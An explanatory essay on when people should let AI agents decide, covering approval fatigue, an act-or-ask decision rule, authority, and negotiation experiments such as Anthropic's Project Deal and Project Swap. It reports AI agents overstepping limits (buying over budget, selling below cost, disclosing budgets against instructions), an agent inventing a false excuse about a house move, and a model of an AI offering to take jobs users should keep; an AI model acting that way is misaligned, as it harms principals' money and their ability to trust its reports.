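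These numbers come from Anthropic, which sells Claude Code, and they exclude sessions that ran without a person present. Anthropic says such sessions make up a substantial share of use, so the 70% probably overstates how much planning people do across all of Claude Code's work. Still, the study measured what users did, which makes it more reliable than a survey of what they would be willing to do.

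### Why approval turns into a formality

In the same study, Claude wrote an average of 2,400 words per turn, and a typical session had about four turns. At an ordinary reading speed of 240 words a minute, a turn takes ten minutes to read and a session takes about 40. Code usually takes longer to read than prose, and a user who runs three agents at once has three times as much to read.

People other than programmers have this problem too. In October 2026, Anthropic reported that even non-technical staff would need half the working week to read everything their agents produce. People with other work to do won't read that much, so they have to skim, take samples or rely on the agent's own summary, which is not an independent check of its work.

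Approval prompts add to the load, and after enough of them people stop reading. Suppose an agent asks permission 40 times in an afternoon and every request is harmless. Reading each one carefully takes time and prevents nothing, so the user understandably learns to click "yes" without reading. By the next day the user may approve requests within a second, including a 41st that looks like the others but would delete the wrong folder. The second official at Citigroup, who missed an $81 trillion error, was in much the same position, since most payments that reach a checker are fine.

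More approval prompts can make an agent less safe, because each trivial request uses up some of a person's limited attention for the day. A plan lets the user focus on one document while changes are still easy to make. But a user who receives ten plans a day and has never had to correct one may stop reading them carefully too.

An agent can save the user's attention by asking only when it is unsure. Anthropic trains Claude on ambiguous situations and rewards it for pausing instead of assuming. Claude checks in about twice as often on complex tasks as on simple ones, while users interrupt only slightly more often. So the agent now identifies some of the decisions that need a person. But as with the exception queues in data entry, the agent doesn't ask about mistakes it hasn't detected. How often it should ask depends on how harmful a mistake would be compared with an interruption.

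### Why programmers went first

Programmers can read less of an agent's code because a computer can check much of the work. A test is a short program that runs the new code and compares the result with the right answer. If an agent changes how a shop calculates delivery charges, a few hundred tests can run in seconds and show whether anything that used to work has broken. No such test exists for a request like "a decent quiet machine". Tests of code also miss the same kinds of errors as validation rules, and an agent that writes both the code and its tests can build the same misunderstanding into both.

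Mistakes in code are also easy to undo, because programmers use version control, which saves each set of changes and can restore an earlier state. The agent usually works on a copy, so a bad change wastes a few minutes and no customer sees it. If an agent buys the wrong washing machine, someone has to send it back. Coding's advantage shrinks as agents move from writing software to running it, because an error in a live system can reach customers before anyone has time to reverse it. In Anthropic's data, the share of sessions spent on deploying, configuring and monitoring software rose from 14% to 21% in seven months.

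Agents also do more per instruction for users who know the subject. Anthropic had Claude rate each user's expertise at the task. A novice's instruction led to about five actions and 600 words of output, while an expert's led to 12 actions and 3,200 words. A session was a verified success if it achieved its aim and left hard evidence, such as a passed test. Novices reached this in 15% of sessions, and users rated intermediate or higher in 28% to 33%. Under a looser definition that includes partial success, the rates were 77% for novices and 91% to 92% for the others.

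The ratings may exaggerate the effect, because Claude judged expertise partly by whether the user corrected Claude or Claude corrected the user, and a competent person can look like a beginner in a session that is going badly. But the pattern held when Anthropic compared sessions with the same kind of work and similar estimated value. The pattern also had little to do with whether the user was a programmer by trade. In sessions that produced code, people in software jobs reached verified success 34% of the time and everyone else 29%. Users seem to do better when they know the problem well enough to give precise instructions and recognise a wrong answer.

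Most people who buy a washing machine do so perhaps once in ten years, so they never get the hundreds of sessions in which a programmer learns what an agent gets wrong. Buying groceries is closer to programming. A household that orders food every week soon finds out whether its agent buys the right milk, and a mistake costs very little.

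## When is it worth letting an agent decide?

Shahidi and colleagues give two main reasons why people use an agent. The agent may make a better decision than they would, because it can compare more options or has better information about the market. Or it may make a similar or slightly worse decision but save them a lot of effort. A household that lets an agent order its groceries mostly does so for the second reason, since it gets the same milk and saves half an hour. Agents also make it worth doing some jobs that nobody would do by hand, such as comparing forty broadband tariffs every month in case one is $3 cheaper.

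People who delegate to save effort accept a few mistakes in return. How many they should accept depends on how much harm each mistake does and how much effort they save.

### A rule for acting without asking

Suppose an agent has picked a printer cartridge and can either order it straight away or show it to the buyer first. Let p be the chance that the pick is right, G the buyer's gain if it is right, L the buyer's loss if it is wrong, and c the amount the buyer would pay to avoid being interrupted.

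If the agent orders without asking, the buyer can expect pG − (1 − p)L on average. If it asks, and the buyer spots every wrong pick and swaps it for the right one, the buyer always gets G but pays c, which leaves G − c. Acting without asking is better when the first amount is larger, which simplifies to:

c > (1 − p)(G + L)

The right-hand side is the chance of a mistake multiplied by its full cost. That cost includes both G and L, because a buyer who gets the wrong cartridge loses perhaps $15 on something useless and also misses the $5 benefit of the right one. Equivalently, the agent should act alone only if p is above 1 − c/(G + L).

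These numbers are illustrative. If checking an ink order takes $1 of attention and G + L is $20, the agent should order alone when it is more than 95% likely to be right. For a broadband contract, with $10 of attention and $400 at stake, the threshold is 97.5%. For a flat, with $20 of attention and $5,000 at stake, it is 99.6%. The agent can be wrong about once in 20 ink orders, once in 40 broadband contracts and once in 250 flats. The threshold is higher for the flat than for the ink because checking takes 20 times as much attention, but a mistake costs 250 times as much.

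### Who knows how often the agent is right

To use the rule, somebody has to know p. A person who reorders ink can count how often the agent gets the order right. An agent that was right only 95% of the time would get 60 orders in a row right less than one time in twenty, so 60 faultless orders are fairly good evidence that the agent meets the ink threshold. Equally good evidence for the other thresholds would take about 120 faultless broadband contracts or 750 faultless flat rentals. A tenant will never rent that many flats, so they have to rely on the agent's record with other people or on the agent's own estimate.

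Other people's results are less useful to a tenant with unusual needs. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) splits the expected loss from delegating to generative AI into the part caused by the AI's bias relative to what suits people on average and the part caused by its failure to adapt to the particular person. The second part grows with the square of how far that person's ideal choice is from the typical one, so someone twice as far away loses four times as much from it. An agent that picks good broadband for most households may do badly for someone who uploads video all night.

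The agent's own estimate of its reliability may not protect the user, because the agent may offer to do a job the user should keep. *Delegation and Oversight* (Caro-Burnett, 2026) models an AI that knows how reliable it is at a task and a user who doesn't. Both benefit when the AI does the work well, but the AI's payoff leaves out what the user would have gained by keeping the job. Suppose the job is worth 10 points to the user if they do it themselves and 14 if the AI does it flawlessly, but the AI expects to lose 6 of those 14 through errors. Delegation is then worth 8, so the user should keep the job. The AI still offers to go ahead, because 8 is more than the zero it gets by declining, and the user can't tell this offer from one where the expected loss is only 1. The model assumes this mismatch in payoffs and doesn't show that it exists in real products, but a developer could easily create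 it by judging an agent on the number of tasks it completes.

### When the person checks carelessly

The rule so far assumes that the buyer catches every mistake. Some people accept AI recommendations even when these are wrong, and too much trust can leave them worse off than either the AI or the person working alone, according to *Beyond Predictions* (2025). If a review catches only a share r of the errors, asking prevents only that share of the losses. Acting alone is then better when:

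c > r(1 − p)(G + L)

| Decision | Attention (c) | Stakes (G + L) | Threshold if review catches every error | Threshold if it catches half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Printer ink | $1 | $20 | 95% | 90% |
| Broadband contract | $10 | $400 | 97.5% | 95% |
| Flat | $20 | $5,000 | 99.6% | 99.2% |

Careless review lowers the thresholds, which can make it look as if the agent has become safer. If an ink agent is right 92% of the time and its mistakes cost an average of $1.60 per order, a careful buyer should review its orders, because $1 of attention saves $1.60. A careless buyer, who saves only 80 cents for the same $1, should skip the review. The total cost is then $1 per order for the careful buyer and $1.60 for the careless one, although the agent made the same mistakes for both. Approval fatigue can gradually turn a careful buyer into a careless one.

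A careless buyer can ignore the difference when buying ink, but for a flat it makes more sense to improve the review. Suppose an agent picks the right flat 95% of the time, and its mistakes cost an average of $250 per choice. A tenant who glances at the photos spends $20 and catches half the errors, for a total cost of $145. A tenant who visits the flat spends perhaps $60 in time and travel and catches 90%, for a total of $85. If the tenant is abroad and can't find a better check than the photos, delegating is worthwhile only if choosing a flat some other way would cost more than $145 in time and mistakes.

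The rule also uses averages, so it treats a sure cost of $20 as equal to a 0.4% chance of losing $5,000. A tenant with $5,000 in savings would probably consider the risk worse. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) sets out how an agent might choose between staying silent, asking, assisting and acting, and it adds a cap on the chance of a severe loss. If the tenant accepted no more than a 0.1% chance of losing over $2,000, an agent that was right 99.7% of the time would have to ask, even though it passed the 99.6% threshold.

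Review can also do harm, when a person replaces a good choice with a worse one. Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026), in *Choose Your Agent*, found signs of this in a trading game, where people who could edit an AI's proposals often made good ones worse. If the reviewer spoils a share s of the agent's right picks, the benefit of asking falls to [r(1 − p) − sp](G + L). For an ink agent that is right 90% of the time and a buyer who catches half the errors, review is worth $1 per order. If the buyer also spoils one right pick in fifty, it is worth 64 cents.

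### Acting, asking and doing nothing

In *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), the Microsoft researcher Eric Horvitz worked out when software should act, ask or do nothing. His example was LookOut, a program that read each email its user opened and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule something. If the probability was low, LookOut did nothing. If it was in the middle, LookOut asked the user, and if it was high, LookOut opened the calendar and filled in an appointment. The program learned to estimate these probabilities from about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to the calendar.

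Horvitz's probability, p, is the chance that the person wants the service at all. Suppose an agent notices that a printer is low on ink. Getting a new cartridge is worth $5 (G) to the owner if they want one and loses them $15 (L) if they don't, perhaps because they are about to replace the printer. Answering a question takes $1 worth of their attention (c). Doing nothing is worth zero. Asking is worth pG − c, because the owner gets the ink only if they say yes but has to answer either way. This beats doing nothing when p is above c/G, or 20%. Acting without asking beats asking when p is above 1 − c/L, or about 93%. So the agent should do nothing below 20%, ask between 20% and 93%, and order the ink above that.

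The upper threshold is slightly lower than the earlier rule's 95% because asking achieves less here. If the owner doesn't want ink, asking only avoids the loss, whereas if the agent has picked the wrong cartridge, asking also gets the buyer the right one.

These thresholds depend on the person's situation. Horvitz points out that an unwanted action is more annoying to someone deep in another task, so the software should be surer before it acts. If the user is in a hurry and wants help, failing to act is a bigger problem, so the software can act on a lower probability. If the printer's owner is so busy that answering a question costs them $4, asking is never the best option, and the agent should order the ink if the probability is above 75% and otherwise do nothing.

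LookOut also had a way to avoid bad guesses. When it couldn't work out the day of a meeting, it opened the calendar at the most likely week and let the user finish. An agent looking for a flat could similarly send the user three options when it can't confidently pick one.

How much of a person's attention a question takes also depends on how good it is. In *Ask Less, Ask Better*, Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues (2026) count one unit of attention for each question an agent asks, plus up to one more if it is hard to read and up to one more if it wasn't worth asking. Asking a customer to confirm their only order is nearly pointless, but only the customer can say whether a replacement is acceptable. The researchers tested eight AI models on simulated customer service and shopping tasks. When limited to between one and three questions per task, the agents used 36% to 73% less attention and kept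 86% to 94% of their score with unlimited questions.

Telling the agents to ask sparingly only lowered the average demand on customers' attention from 29.5 to 24.9 on a 100-point scale, compared with 13.7 under a fixed limit. AI models played the customers and scored the questions, so real people might find the same questions more or less tiresome. But when human annotators compared pairs of conversations with equal numbers of questions, their judgments of which took more effort matched the scores 75% of the time.

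An agent can sometimes find the information it needs without asking the person it works for. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models an agent that can search old records before asking. Suppose there is a 60% chance that a household's emails mention the broadband speed it needs, and that each search has a 50% chance of finding the message if it exists. The first search has a 30% chance of success, the second 21% and the third 14%, because each failure makes it more likely that there is nothing to find. Eventually, asking is better than searching again. If the agent has other work to do, it may do better to ask early, because it can keep working while it waits for the answer.

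When several agents work for one person, answering one agent's question can delay the answer to another's. A question about ink that takes a minute to answer could hold up one about a flat that will be gone by the evening. Wang and colleagues prove that no ranking based on each task separately gives the best order in every case. The true value of c therefore depends partly on what else is waiting, which a single agent may not know.

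### The right to decide and control over the decision

A person who approves every purchase has the final say, but may have little influence on what gets bought. In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, a paper about firms, Aghion and Tirole (1997) call the right to decide formal authority and effective control over decisions real authority. A manager with formal authority can overrule a subordinate, but one who knows little about the options usually accepts the subordinate's proposal, because picking something else blindly would probably be worse. Rubber-stamping can therefore be sensible when a manager lacks information, and overloaded managers do more of it.

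In their model, the principal learns enough to judge the options with probability E, and the agent does so with probability e. A principal who is informed picks the best option, worth B. A principal who isn't accepts the agent's favourite, which is worth αB on average, where α is a number up to 1 that measures how well their interests match. Before the cost of learning about the options, the principal can expect:

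EB + (1 − E)eαB

Suppose the best washing machine is worth $100 to a buyer. The buyer knows the market well enough to judge in one purchase out of ten, and the agent does in nine out of ten. The agent's preference then decides 81% of purchases (0.9 × 0.9), even though the buyer presses the approval button every time. If α is 0.9, the buyer gets about $83 of value on average. If α is 0.4, perhaps because shops pay the agent's maker to promote certain machines, the buyer gets about $42, though the approval screen could look the same.

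*Behavioural feasible set* (2026) applies the distinction to AI systems that support managers. A system that proposes the options and frames the trade-offs can gain real authority while managers keep the formal right to sign off. A buyer who wants some of that control back needs information the agent did not select, such as a price from another shop or a list of the machines it rejected, with the reasons.

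Aghion and Tirole also found that giving up formal authority gives a subordinate more reason to work hard at finding good projects, because the boss can't overrule them. This probably matters much less for AI agents, because a developer can make the software search equally thoroughly whether or not the buyer has a veto. The main benefit of giving up the veto is then probably the attention it saves, which the rule already includes.

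### Selling a house and buying one

Shahidi and colleagues expect the number of separate things a person cares about in a decision to be a key predictor of whether they will use an agent for it. In their housing example, the seller has two main wishes, while the buyer may have a dozen.

Suppose an agent understands each wish correctly 98% of the time and its mistakes are unrelated. It gets both of the seller's wishes right 96% of the time, but all twelve of the buyer's only 78% of the time. To get all twelve right 99.6% of the time, it could misunderstand each wish only about once in 3,000 times. This calculation is too harsh, since a buyer can be happy with a home that has the wrong style of kitchen. But it shows how p can fall even when the agent is good at each part of the job.

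More searching can't always make up for these misunderstandings. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) describes a model by Liang in which everyone has an AI "clone" that looks for a match on their behalf. The clones can search an unlimited population with almost no effort, but each represents its person slightly inaccurately. When enough characteristics matter, people do better by meeting just two candidates themselves.

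Shahidi and colleagues nevertheless expect agents to catch on first in markets such as property and recruitment, where the stakes are high and many people already use human agents. This is compatible with the rule if people delegate only the search. Estate agents find houses, arrange viewings and pass on offers, but the buyer chooses the house. The agent needs only a few firm limits for the search, such as the price, the area and the number of bedrooms, and the buyer can apply other wishes at the viewing without having to put them into words. An AI agent could do the same job for a tenant, who would save most of the effort and still make the final choice, where p is lowest.

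### The value of deciding for oneself

The rule treats the attention a decision takes only as a drawback, but people often want to decide for themselves even if they gain nothing else from it. Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014), in *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, measured this in a laboratory. They paired human participants as principals and agents. Whoever held the right to decide chose a project and how much effort to put into it, and more effort cost more but made success more likely. Each principal stated the minimum effort they would require from the agent to hand over the decision. At that level, keeping the decision and handing it over should be equally attractive to the principal.

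Keeping control and handing it over each amounted to a lottery with known prizes and odds. The principals later priced both lotteries as plain gambles, with no decision attached. Someone who cared only about money would have priced them equally. On average, the principals valued the lottery from handing over control about 17% more than the one from keeping it. They had required a better gamble before giving up the decision, and the difference shows how much they valued making it themselves.

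If v is this value, and the person gets it whenever the agent asks, acting alone is better only when c exceeds r(1 − p)(G + L) + v. If a buyer who catches every error valued choosing ink at 17% of the $5 gain, or 85 cents, the threshold would rise from 95% to just over 99%. Few people enjoy choosing ink that much, and a laboratory game is weak evidence about a household chore. For someone who would pay 50 cents to avoid the choice, v is negative and the threshold falls to 92.5%.

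People's stated preferences are consistent with this. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) surveyed 289 American adults about 45 everyday and work tasks. Those who worried about losing personal fulfilment wanted less automation, and many participants were happy for AI to do much of a task if a person kept oversight or the final decision. *Preference Is Not Permission* (2026) cites a survey of 25,590 people in which 74% would delegate routine shopping tasks, but only about one in ten would let an agent complete a purchase on its own. After Zhu and colleagues' trading game, 44% of the 243 players preferred the AI that gave advice and 19% preferred the one that acted for them, even though only the second showed any sign of raising a group's gains.

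Some of this reluctance may come from a wrong estimate of p rather than a wish to decide. In five studies reported in *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015), participants watched a statistical algorithm make forecasts, a person make them, both or neither, and then chose whose future forecasts would determine their pay. Those who had seen the algorithm forecast were less likely to choose it, even when they had seen it beat the person, because they lost confidence in it faster than in the person after the same mistake. A buyer who reacts this way to one wrong cartridge may go back to checking every order from an agent that is right 98% of the time.

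*Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) found that people followed advice on numerical estimates and forecasts more closely when they believed it came from an algorithm rather than a person. In older studies cited in the paper, people preferred friends to recommender systems for books, films and jokes. These experiments used simpler software than today's agents, and most tested advice rather than delegation, but they suggest that people's reluctance to rely on agents will vary by task and be stronger where personal taste matters.

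In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found that people were much more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly. The size of the adjustment they were allowed made surprisingly little difference. An approval button may therefore satisfy much of a buyer's wish to decide. But if the buyer knows nothing about the alternatives, the agent is still really making the decision, and the button makes the buyer more comfortable without improving the choice.

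### Choices that form a person's tastes

Making a choice can change what a person wants. A tenant might start out looking for a big kitchen and realise at the fourth viewing that they care more about morning light. An agent that rented the first flat with a big kitchen would have followed the tenant's description but still chosen badly. The rule defines p as the chance that the agent's choice is right, which assumes that a right answer already exists.

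The same is true of music, books, clothes and food. People often learn to like olives or jazz by trying them several times, and an agent that predicts tastes from past orders may never suggest either. Depending on how the developer designed it, an agent could instead introduce people to things they would never have found. It is hard for them to tell which is happening, because they don't see what the agent leaves out.

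Choosing also maintains the knowledge people need to review an agent's decisions well. A household that has let an agent renew its broadband for ten years may no longer know what a reasonable price is, so it catches fewer errors than it did at the start. It could relearn the prices by handling every third renewal itself, though that would take some attention.

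## How well do agents represent people in a negotiation?

Suppose someone asks an agent to sell their old bicycle and buy a second-hand bookcase. The agent has to learn what the person wants, such as a bookcase that fits under a window. Then it has to find a buyer for the bicycle and a seller with a suitable bookcase, and bargain with each over the price.

Poor bargaining usually does less harm than missing a sale or buying the wrong thing. If the bicycle is worth $20 to its owner and $80 to a buyer, a sale at any price in between makes them $60 better off in total, and bargaining only decides how they split that gain. An agent that accepts $40 when it could have had $60 costs its owner $20. An agent that never finds the buyer costs the owner the whole gain from the sale, and one that buys a bookcase too tall for the window wastes the owner's money even if it gets a low price.

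Bargaining is also the easiest of these abilities to score because it ends in a number, and some early tests of AI agents measured little else.

### Early tests of bargaining

In *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025), Zhu, Sun and colleagues had nine AI models haggle over real products. They collected retail prices for 100 products (cars, electronic devices and properties) and had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, estimate what the seller had paid for each. For 50 of these products, each model played both buyer and seller against every other model and against a copy of itself.

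Both agents had the retail price, but only the seller had its cost. The buyer had a budget, which ranged from 20% above the retail price to 20% below the seller's cost. At the lowest budget, no deal could suit both sides, so the right move was to walk away. A negotiation that reached 30 rounds without agreement counted as a rejection.

OpenAI's o3 was best at moving the price in its favour, and the much older GPT-3.5 was worst. But a seller's total profit also depends on how many deals it closes. Both o3 and GPT-4o-mini closed fewer than average. GPT-4o-mini had the highest profit rate but lost so many deals that its total profit suffered. GPT-4.1 balanced price and closing deals better and made the highest total profit, 13.3 times as much as GPT-3.5.

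Zhu and colleagues measured the cost of having a weaker agent by putting DeepSeek-R1, one of the strongest negotiators, on both sides and then replacing one side with a weaker model. Weaker buyers paid 1% to 2% more, while weaker sellers earned 7% to 14% less. On a £400 washing machine, the buyer would pay up to £8 more and the seller would earn up to £56 less. This may be because sellers knew the lowest price they could accept, which gave a capable model more information to use, while buyers had to guess that price.

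Some agents also broke the limits the researchers set. Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, bought over budget in 11.8% of cases and sold below cost in 7.9%. For GPT-3.5, the figures were 6.3% and 5.8%. The agents that bargained well were not always the best at keeping to their limits. For example, o3 went over budget in 2.7% of cases, while GPT-4o-mini did so in only 0.4%. Agents overspent only when their budget was below the retail price, so the risk fell on buyers with less to spend.

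When given a generous budget, many buyer agents told the seller the amount early, although their instructions said to reveal it only if necessary. The seller then based its offers on that number, and some buyers agreed to pay more than the retail price. Even agents that avoided this tended to accept the first price within a large budget. Average discounts differed by nearly nine percentage points between the budget level where agents bargained hardest and the one where they bargained least.

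This makes it harder to decide what to tell an agent. On eBay, a bidder can safely enter the most they would pay, because the other bidders determine the price. If an AI agent haggles instead, telling it that maximum can raise the price. A buyer who would pay £480 for a washing machine might do better to give the agent a limit of £380, and raise the limit if the agent can't get a deal.

Newer models have overtaken all nine in the study, so its exact error rates are out of date. A company can also prevent over-budget purchases without relying on the model, by having payment software refuse any amount above a limit. It is harder to catch an agent that settles too early, because the price is within the limit and the buyer sees only an amount they had said they could afford.

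### A market with real belongings

The buyers in those tests were imaginary, so the tests couldn't measure whether people were satisfied with what they got. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) used real people and their belongings. In December 2025, the company recruited 69 employees at its San Francisco office and gave each $100 to spend. Claude interviewed each person for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how their agent should negotiate. Their answers went into the agent's system prompt, the standing instructions given to a model before it starts.

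The market ran for a week in Slack, a workplace messaging app. A program went through the agents in random order, and each could list an item, make an offer or close a deal. The agents haggled in ordinary language, without a set procedure. They could not ask the people they represented anything once trading began, and no person approved the deals. Anthropic says it doesn't think people should use agents this way outside an experiment.

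Four versions of the market ran in parallel, with the same people and goods. In two, everyone's agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, the company's most capable model at the time. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model. People would hand over their goods based on the deals in only one version, and they did not know which until they had completed a survey about all four.

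The real version was one of the all-Opus markets, where the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, from more than 500 listed items. The employees then met to exchange the goods, which included a snowboard and a bag of 19 ping-pong balls. When asked, 46% said they would pay for an agent like this.

Participants also rated the fairness of individual deals from 1 (unfair to one side) to 7 (unfair to the other). The average was close to 4, the midpoint. Equal numbers of deals favouring each side could also produce that average, but participants said in other answers that they were broadly satisfied.

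These participants were probably easier to please than most shoppers, because they had volunteered, worked for the company that makes Claude, were spending the company's money and were dealing with colleagues. Only 52 of the 69 finished the survey. The experiment had no comparison group of people who haggled for themselves, so it shows that agents can run such a market but not whether they did better than the participants would have.

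The agents were also friendly towards each other. One employee, Mikaela, had told her agent it could buy itself a gift for under $5. The agent offered $3 for the ping-pong balls and mentioned the $5 limit in the same message. The seller's agent welcomed the offer and did not ask for more. A shop's agent, set up to earn as much as possible, might have asked for $4.99.

### What a stronger model was worth

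The two mixed markets measured the agent-quality gap, the difference in results between people whose agents run on stronger and weaker models. The same person, with the same belongings and instructions, could have Opus in one market and Haiku in the other.

People with Opus completed about two more deals each, a large difference given that participants in the real market averaged only 5.4 deals (186 deals with two sides each, shared among 69 people). If the models had been equally good, a gap that large would have appeared by chance in about one in 1,000 experiments. Items were also about seven percentage points more likely to sell when Opus offered them, but that result fell just short of statistical significance.

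Prices are a clearer measure than the number of deals, because extra deals are only worth having if people like what they get. Anthropic compared 44 items that Opus sold in one mixed market and Haiku sold in the other, and Opus got $3.64 more per item on average. Opus sold a broken folding bike for $65, while Haiku sold it to the same buyer for $38. Opus asked $60 for a lab-grown ruby, and several interested agents bid the price up to $65. Haiku asked $40 for the same ruby and let a buyer talk it down to $35.

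A broader comparison used all four markets and the 161 items that sold at least twice:

| | Effect of having Opus instead of Haiku | Share of the median price ($12.00) | Share of the mean price ($20.05) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selling | $2.68 more per item | 22% | 13% |
| Buying | $2.45 less per item | 20% | 12% |

At roughly $2.50 a deal, someone who made five or six deals through Haiku would have been about $14 worse off, which is noticeable on a budget of $100. This estimate may be too high because the models were randomly assigned but the deals were not, and Anthropic points out that Opus may have got better prices partly by finding better opportunities.

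Unlike in the earlier tests, the stronger model helped buyers almost as much as sellers. This is probably because used goods, such as a broken folding bike, have no obvious price, which leaves more room for a good negotiator on either side. With a new washing machine, both sides can see the retail price, so even a weak agent can estimate what the buyer should pay.

When both sides have Opus, these advantages nearly cancel out, because the seller's agent raises the price by $2.68 and the buyer's agent lowers it by $2.45. A better model therefore helps its user in bargaining mainly when the other side doesn't have one, whereas better matching can help both sides.

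### Why people didn't notice

People rated Opus's deals 4.05 for fairness and Haiku's 4.06. They were about 0.2 points more satisfied, on a seven-point scale, with the deals Opus made for them, but chance could easily explain that difference. They also ranked their four sets of purchases and sales from best to worst. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 ranked the Opus set higher and 11 ranked the Haiku set higher.

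Baronchelli (2026), in *Who governs the swarm?*, explains this by saying that people could see the deal they got but not the one they might have got. That is true of ordinary shopping, but participants in Project Deal saw the results of all four markets before ranking them, so they could compare outcomes.

Perhaps they cared more about what they got than what they paid. Someone who lost $14 on prices but got a book they had wanted for years could sensibly prefer that outcome. The ranking reflects both matching and bargaining, and a lucky match could easily outweigh a few dollars.

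The survey was also too small to show that people can't tell the difference. With 28 people, at least 20 would have had to prefer the same model for the result to be statistically significant by the usual test. The 17 to 11 split is consistent with nobody being able to tell the models apart, but also with nearly two-thirds of people preferring the stronger model's results.

A shopper who has one agent and sees one result has much less information than these participants had. If people across a whole market don't notice such gaps, the gaps could add to existing inequality.

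### Telling an agent to bargain hard

People with a weaker model might hope to make up for it with better instructions. Some participants in Project Deal told their agents to negotiate hard and start with very low offers. Others wanted their colleagues to think of them as nice. Anthropic had Claude read the interviews and identify who had asked for aggressive bargaining, then compared the results.

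Aggressive sellers got about $6 more per item, but they had also asked for about $26 more in their interviews, perhaps because they owned better things. Adjusting for the asking price reduced the advantage to around $1, which could be chance. The data did not show that aggressive sellers' items were more likely to sell, and aggressive buyers did not pay less.

The agents did respond to their instructions. Rowan, another employee, asked for an agent that talked like an exasperated cowboy down on his luck, and it stayed in character in every negotiation Anthropic quotes. It complained of holes in its boots, offered $55 for the folding bike, which was listed at about $75, and settled at $65. An agent can apparently change its tone a great deal without much effect on the price.

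A small effect can go undetected in a market of 69 people, so these results don't prove that instructions are useless. Anthropic notes that they are in some tension with a 2025 study by the economists Imas, Lee and Misra, who found that how people prompt their agents affects how well the agents perform. Anthropic tested the question in a second experiment with many more negotiations.

### What an agent learns in five minutes

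Anthropic's *Project Swap*, published in September 2026, was a more controlled sequel. Employees in six offices each brought a book to give away and chatted briefly with Claude about what they liked to read. Each then sent an agent onto a trading floor to pitch and haggle with other people's agents. The aim was for everyone to go home with a summer read they would enjoy.

Anthropic then reran every trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions. In a single run, an agent may do well because it happens to meet the right trading partner early, but such luck tends to even out over dozens of runs. The model again affected negotiating results more than the instructions did. This makes the finding from Project Deal more convincing, though both experiments used Anthropic's own employees and models.

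Project Swap also measured how well each agent understood its principal, which Project Deal could not do. Finding out what a principal wants, through questions, past behaviour or both, is called preference elicitation. Project Deal relied on one short interview and kept no separate record of people's wishes to check the agents against, so the only evidence of misunderstanding came from odd cases. One agent judged its principal's taste correctly but bought him exactly the same snowboard he already owned, apparently because it didn't know he had it. One more interview question or a request for approval would have prevented the purchase.

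An agent that lacks information may also make it up. While two agents in Project Deal were arranging for one employee to spend a day with another's dog, one of them apologised for a late reply and blamed a house move that it had invented. This did no harm, and the visit went ahead. It would be more serious if an agent falsely told a buyer that a bicycle had just had new brakes fitted.

In Project Swap, participants ranked ten books according to their interests, and the agent ranked the same books for them. After a five-minute chat, the agent and the participant preferred the same book in 61% of the 45 possible pairs, or about 27. Random guesses would have matched in 22 or 23.

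Anthropic calls this surprisingly good for such a short conversation. It still leaves the agent far from knowing what to choose. Suppose that people's enjoyment of the books and the agent's guesses both follow a bell curve. If they agree on a share *a* of pairs, the correlation between them is:

r = sin(π(a − ½))

For 61% agreement, r is about 0.34. On the same assumption, an agent that picks its top-ranked book gives the person it represents, on average, 34% of the improvement over a random book that a perfectly informed agent would achieve. With 75% agreement, the share would be 71%.

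The agents probably learned more than these percentages suggest. Someone who ranks ten books may have a clear favourite and least favourite but put the middle ones in almost any order, and might order them differently the next day. No agent could predict the order of those middle books, and getting it wrong hardly matters.

According to Anthropic, the agents traded well, and the market fell short mostly because they knew too little about the people they represented. Many of the agents in Visa's shopping tests had the same problem. Agents therefore now seem worse at learning what a person wants than at bargaining or finding a match.

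There is less evidence on how well agents find matches than on how well they bargain. In Project Deal's real market, roughly a third of the listed items sold, but nobody knows how many of the others had a willing buyer in the building. An agent's ability to find matches also depends on how accurate its information about its principal is. If it has the principal down as a fan of crime novels when they prefer history, a thorough search can still produce the wrong book.

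A longer interview could help, but it takes up attention that delegation is meant to save. Suppose that the best of ten books is worth $10 more to a reader than a random one, and that another ten minutes of questions would raise agreement from 61% to 75%. Under the bell-curve assumption, the extra questions would be worth about $3.70, and many people would rather skip them. If the best of ten flats were worth $5,000 more to a tenant than a random one, the same improvement would be worth over $1,800.

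An agent could also ask better questions in the same five minutes. People asked "What do you like to read?" may list respectable authors, but they have to state a preference if asked to choose between two real books. An agent with access to past orders could begin with what the person bought and finished. It could also save some questions until it has found a specific option, since a tenant can answer "Would you accept a ground-floor flat with a garden?" more easily than they can list everything they want in a home. The agents in both of Anthropic's markets had to work from one conversation, but most agents in real use could ask the person more questions later.

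### What the seller learns

An agent that knows more about the person it represents can also reveal more about them. In *When Agents Shop for You*, Alavi and Nozari (2026) tested whether a seller could infer the most a buyer would pay from how the buyer's agent shopped.

Researchers had an AI agent shop for wireless headphones in 720 short conversations with a seller's agent. In half of them, the buyer's agent had a description of the person it was buying for but no budget. One such person was a consultant who travelled often and wanted strong noise cancellation for long flights. The researchers wrote each description to suggest one of six maximum prices, from $50 to $500, without stating it. In the other half, the agent had one of those six amounts as a budget, no description of the person, and strict instructions to keep the amount secret. Another AI model then read each conversation and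 estimated the most the buyer would pay.

The estimates rose by about $100 for every $100 increase in the intended maximum when the agent had a description, but by only $21 when it had a secret budget. Individual estimates were still rough, off by an average of $48 with descriptions and $92 with budgets.

Removing every mention of the person's job, lifestyle and possessions from the conversations made little difference, and the estimates still rose by $93 for every $100. Alavi and Nozari conclude that the agent reveals the price through how it shops. An agent for a student might hesitate over a $40 difference between two models, while one for a consultant might ask about comfort on long flights and barely mention the price. Both are shopping as their principals would want. Telling the agent to keep a secret therefore doesn't help, because it isn't disclosing anything it was told to hide.

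The study used invented shoppers, which limits what it can show about real ones. The researchers chose the maximum price each description should suggest, so the second model only had to recognise the same stereotype. A real consultant might be saving for a house and refuse to pay more than $80. A seller that relied on the stereotype would sometimes quote too high a price and lose the sale.

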